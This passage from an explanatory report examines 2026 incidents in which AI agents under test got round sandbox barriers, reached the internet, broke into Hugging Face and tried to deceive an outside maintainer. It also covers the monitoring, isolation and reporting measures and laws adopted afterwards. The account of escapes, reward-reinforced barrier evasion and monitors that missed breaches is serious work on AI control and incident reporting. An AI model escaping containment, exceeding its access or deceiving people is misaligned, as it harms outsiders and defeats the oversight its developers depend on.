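Training runs combine some of the risks of both uses. OpenAI traced its trouble back to a training run on 8 May, when an agent could not reach the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet and tried to get internet access. If a model finishes a training task by getting round a barrier and nobody notices, the reward makes it more likely to try that again, which may be how OpenAI's research model learned to do it. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August.

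### What changed after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have since announced measures aimed at most of the recorded causes of containment failure.

| Cause in the record | New measure | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet left open by mistake | No internet by default, and a check of the isolation before each evaluation | Anthropic |
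| Internet opened on an outdated judgement | Staff must justify access each time | AISI |
| Models got through a closed barrier | Stronger isolation, with two separate network barriers at OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| The model could not finish its task | A check that the task has a permitted solution | Anthropic, AISI |
| False or missing instructions | An explicit scope in every prompt | Anthropic |
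| Nobody was watching the run | Live monitoring | All three |
| Staff let an alert pass | A pause unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | OpenAI |

The isolation check has the strongest support, because an open connection played a part in nine of the ten incidents that developers disclosed. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, offline and under close supervision, before the real test begins. The checks will be more useful if someone who didn't build the environment runs them.

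Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the sandbox to reach something outside. But lapses were common enough that the same search found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

The new rule on scope takes little effort to follow and addresses an odd feature of the incidents. Anthropic tells partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". That instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open, whereas telling the model it has no access would mislead it.

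The record also supports checking that tasks are solvable, but this is harder to do. The most revealing tasks for a new model are often ones that no earlier model has solved, and testers can't always tell which of those are impossible. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the unauthorised message board. Shorter runs would therefore be safer, but testers would learn less from them about what a patient attacker could do with the model.

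OpenAI's 30-minute rule deals with the failure of 27 June better than another alarm would, because OpenAI had an alarm that day and the responders let the run continue. Whether staff follow the rule will probably depend on how many false alarms they get. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs involve a real breach, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the harmless runs. Staff will get about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones, and may come to think that pausing a test for every alert is excessive.

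OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A quick response might have protected Hugging Face. But the agents had been on the internet for about three days before the break-in, so the alert could still have come after they had escaped. OpenAI also built this monitoring knowing what it had missed.

AISI had detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the July exercise. Part of the problem was that AISI did not apply a precaution it already had, so a better precaution will help only if staff use it every time.

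### How realistic a test should be

AISI had a reasonable argument for internet access. A model that fails a task offline because it lacks a common tool might succeed for a criminal who lets it download one. A developer relying on the offline test would underestimate the model and release it with too few safeguards, which could harm far more people than a test with internet access would have.

The argument against connected tests is that they expose people who never agreed to take part. A company that hires penetration testers accepts the risk to learn about its own defences, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was put at risk without any such benefit.

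Some compromises create new risks. OpenAI gave its agents an internal service for installing software so they would not have to contact outside sites directly, but that service became their main route to the internet. A simulated internet puts nobody outside the test at risk, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

Testing offline first narrows the dispute. If a model does well enough offline to need the strictest safeguards, it doesn't need a connected test, because the result could not change the decision. Internet access matters most when a model falls just short of that level. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access in outside tests of unreleased models, depending on whether monitors can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. That condition seems sensible, although a monitor can make the same mistake as the model about what is real.

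Testing in an imperfect sandbox would usually be better than not testing. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability that would cause $1 billion of damage if the developer released it without suitable safeguards, and that tests would reveal the ability 80 per cent of the time. Without tests, the average damage would be $50 million. Testing would reduce that to $10 million, and even the careless test programme in the earlier example would add only $5 million.

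But a developer can usually wait a few weeks and test in a better sandbox instead of forgoing the test. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones by the end of August. A delay like that does little harm if the developer also postpones the release. If it releases the model on schedule, or lets staff use it widely in the meantime, it has in effect chosen not to test.

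### What incident reports would have to contain

The calculations above use invented probabilities because developers have not published the real ones. An incident report needs the number of comparable runs as well as the number of incidents to yield a failure rate. It should also include the number of runs in which the boundary was open, how often models tried to cross a closed boundary, which model and safeguards were in use, when the breach began and when the developer noticed it.

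Suppose a developer reports 50,000 runs, of which 400 had an open connection, and two of those 400 ended in an attack on an outsider. Readers could then calculate that the connection was open in 0.8 per cent of runs and that the model attacked an outsider in 0.5 per cent of those.

Developers with no incidents also need to report how many runs they do. If developers with incidents report five incidents in 200,000 runs, while the others do 800,000 runs without an incident and don't report them, the published rate will be five times too high. Reports should also name the supplier of the test environment, so that readers can tell whether several incidents came from one fault.

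*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) proposes a long list of questions for a developer after an incident, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the breach went undetected and whether there were earlier warnings. The answers would help establish causes and detection lags, but the list omits the number of runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a similar proposal, under which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A full investigation could take months, so the log is the more practical source for a rate.

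Near misses also belong in the log, in a separate column. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A voluntary channel can collect useful warnings, but its totals depend heavily on who chooses to report.

Reporting can also penalise the developers who look hardest for incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, while a company that searched nothing could truthfully report none. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that nobody gains by skipping them. Anonymity could conceal a shared supplier, but regulators could avoid that by collecting the names and publishing only the totals.

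### What the law requires

California enacted the best-known American reporting law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

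An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had opposed the law, SB 53, but later that month asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A report that did qualify would not provide a failure rate either, because the law does not require the number of runs. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets. The first annual summary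 is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It could list few incidents or none because the definition is so narrow.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Agent-hours and boundary violations would fit naturally in these summaries, though the law does not currently require developers to report them.

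New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Arnold and Llerena found that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, still listed getting enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so a break-in that did little damage may not count. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable whether the requirement covers pre-release evaluations. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena expected enforcement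 to begin soon. They pointed out that the EU can share what it learns with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

Developers could publish usable figures without waiting for these laws to change. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework. According to METR's guide to the law, commitments in the framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised in its framework to publish quarterly counts of its runs, open connections and breaches would have to do so.
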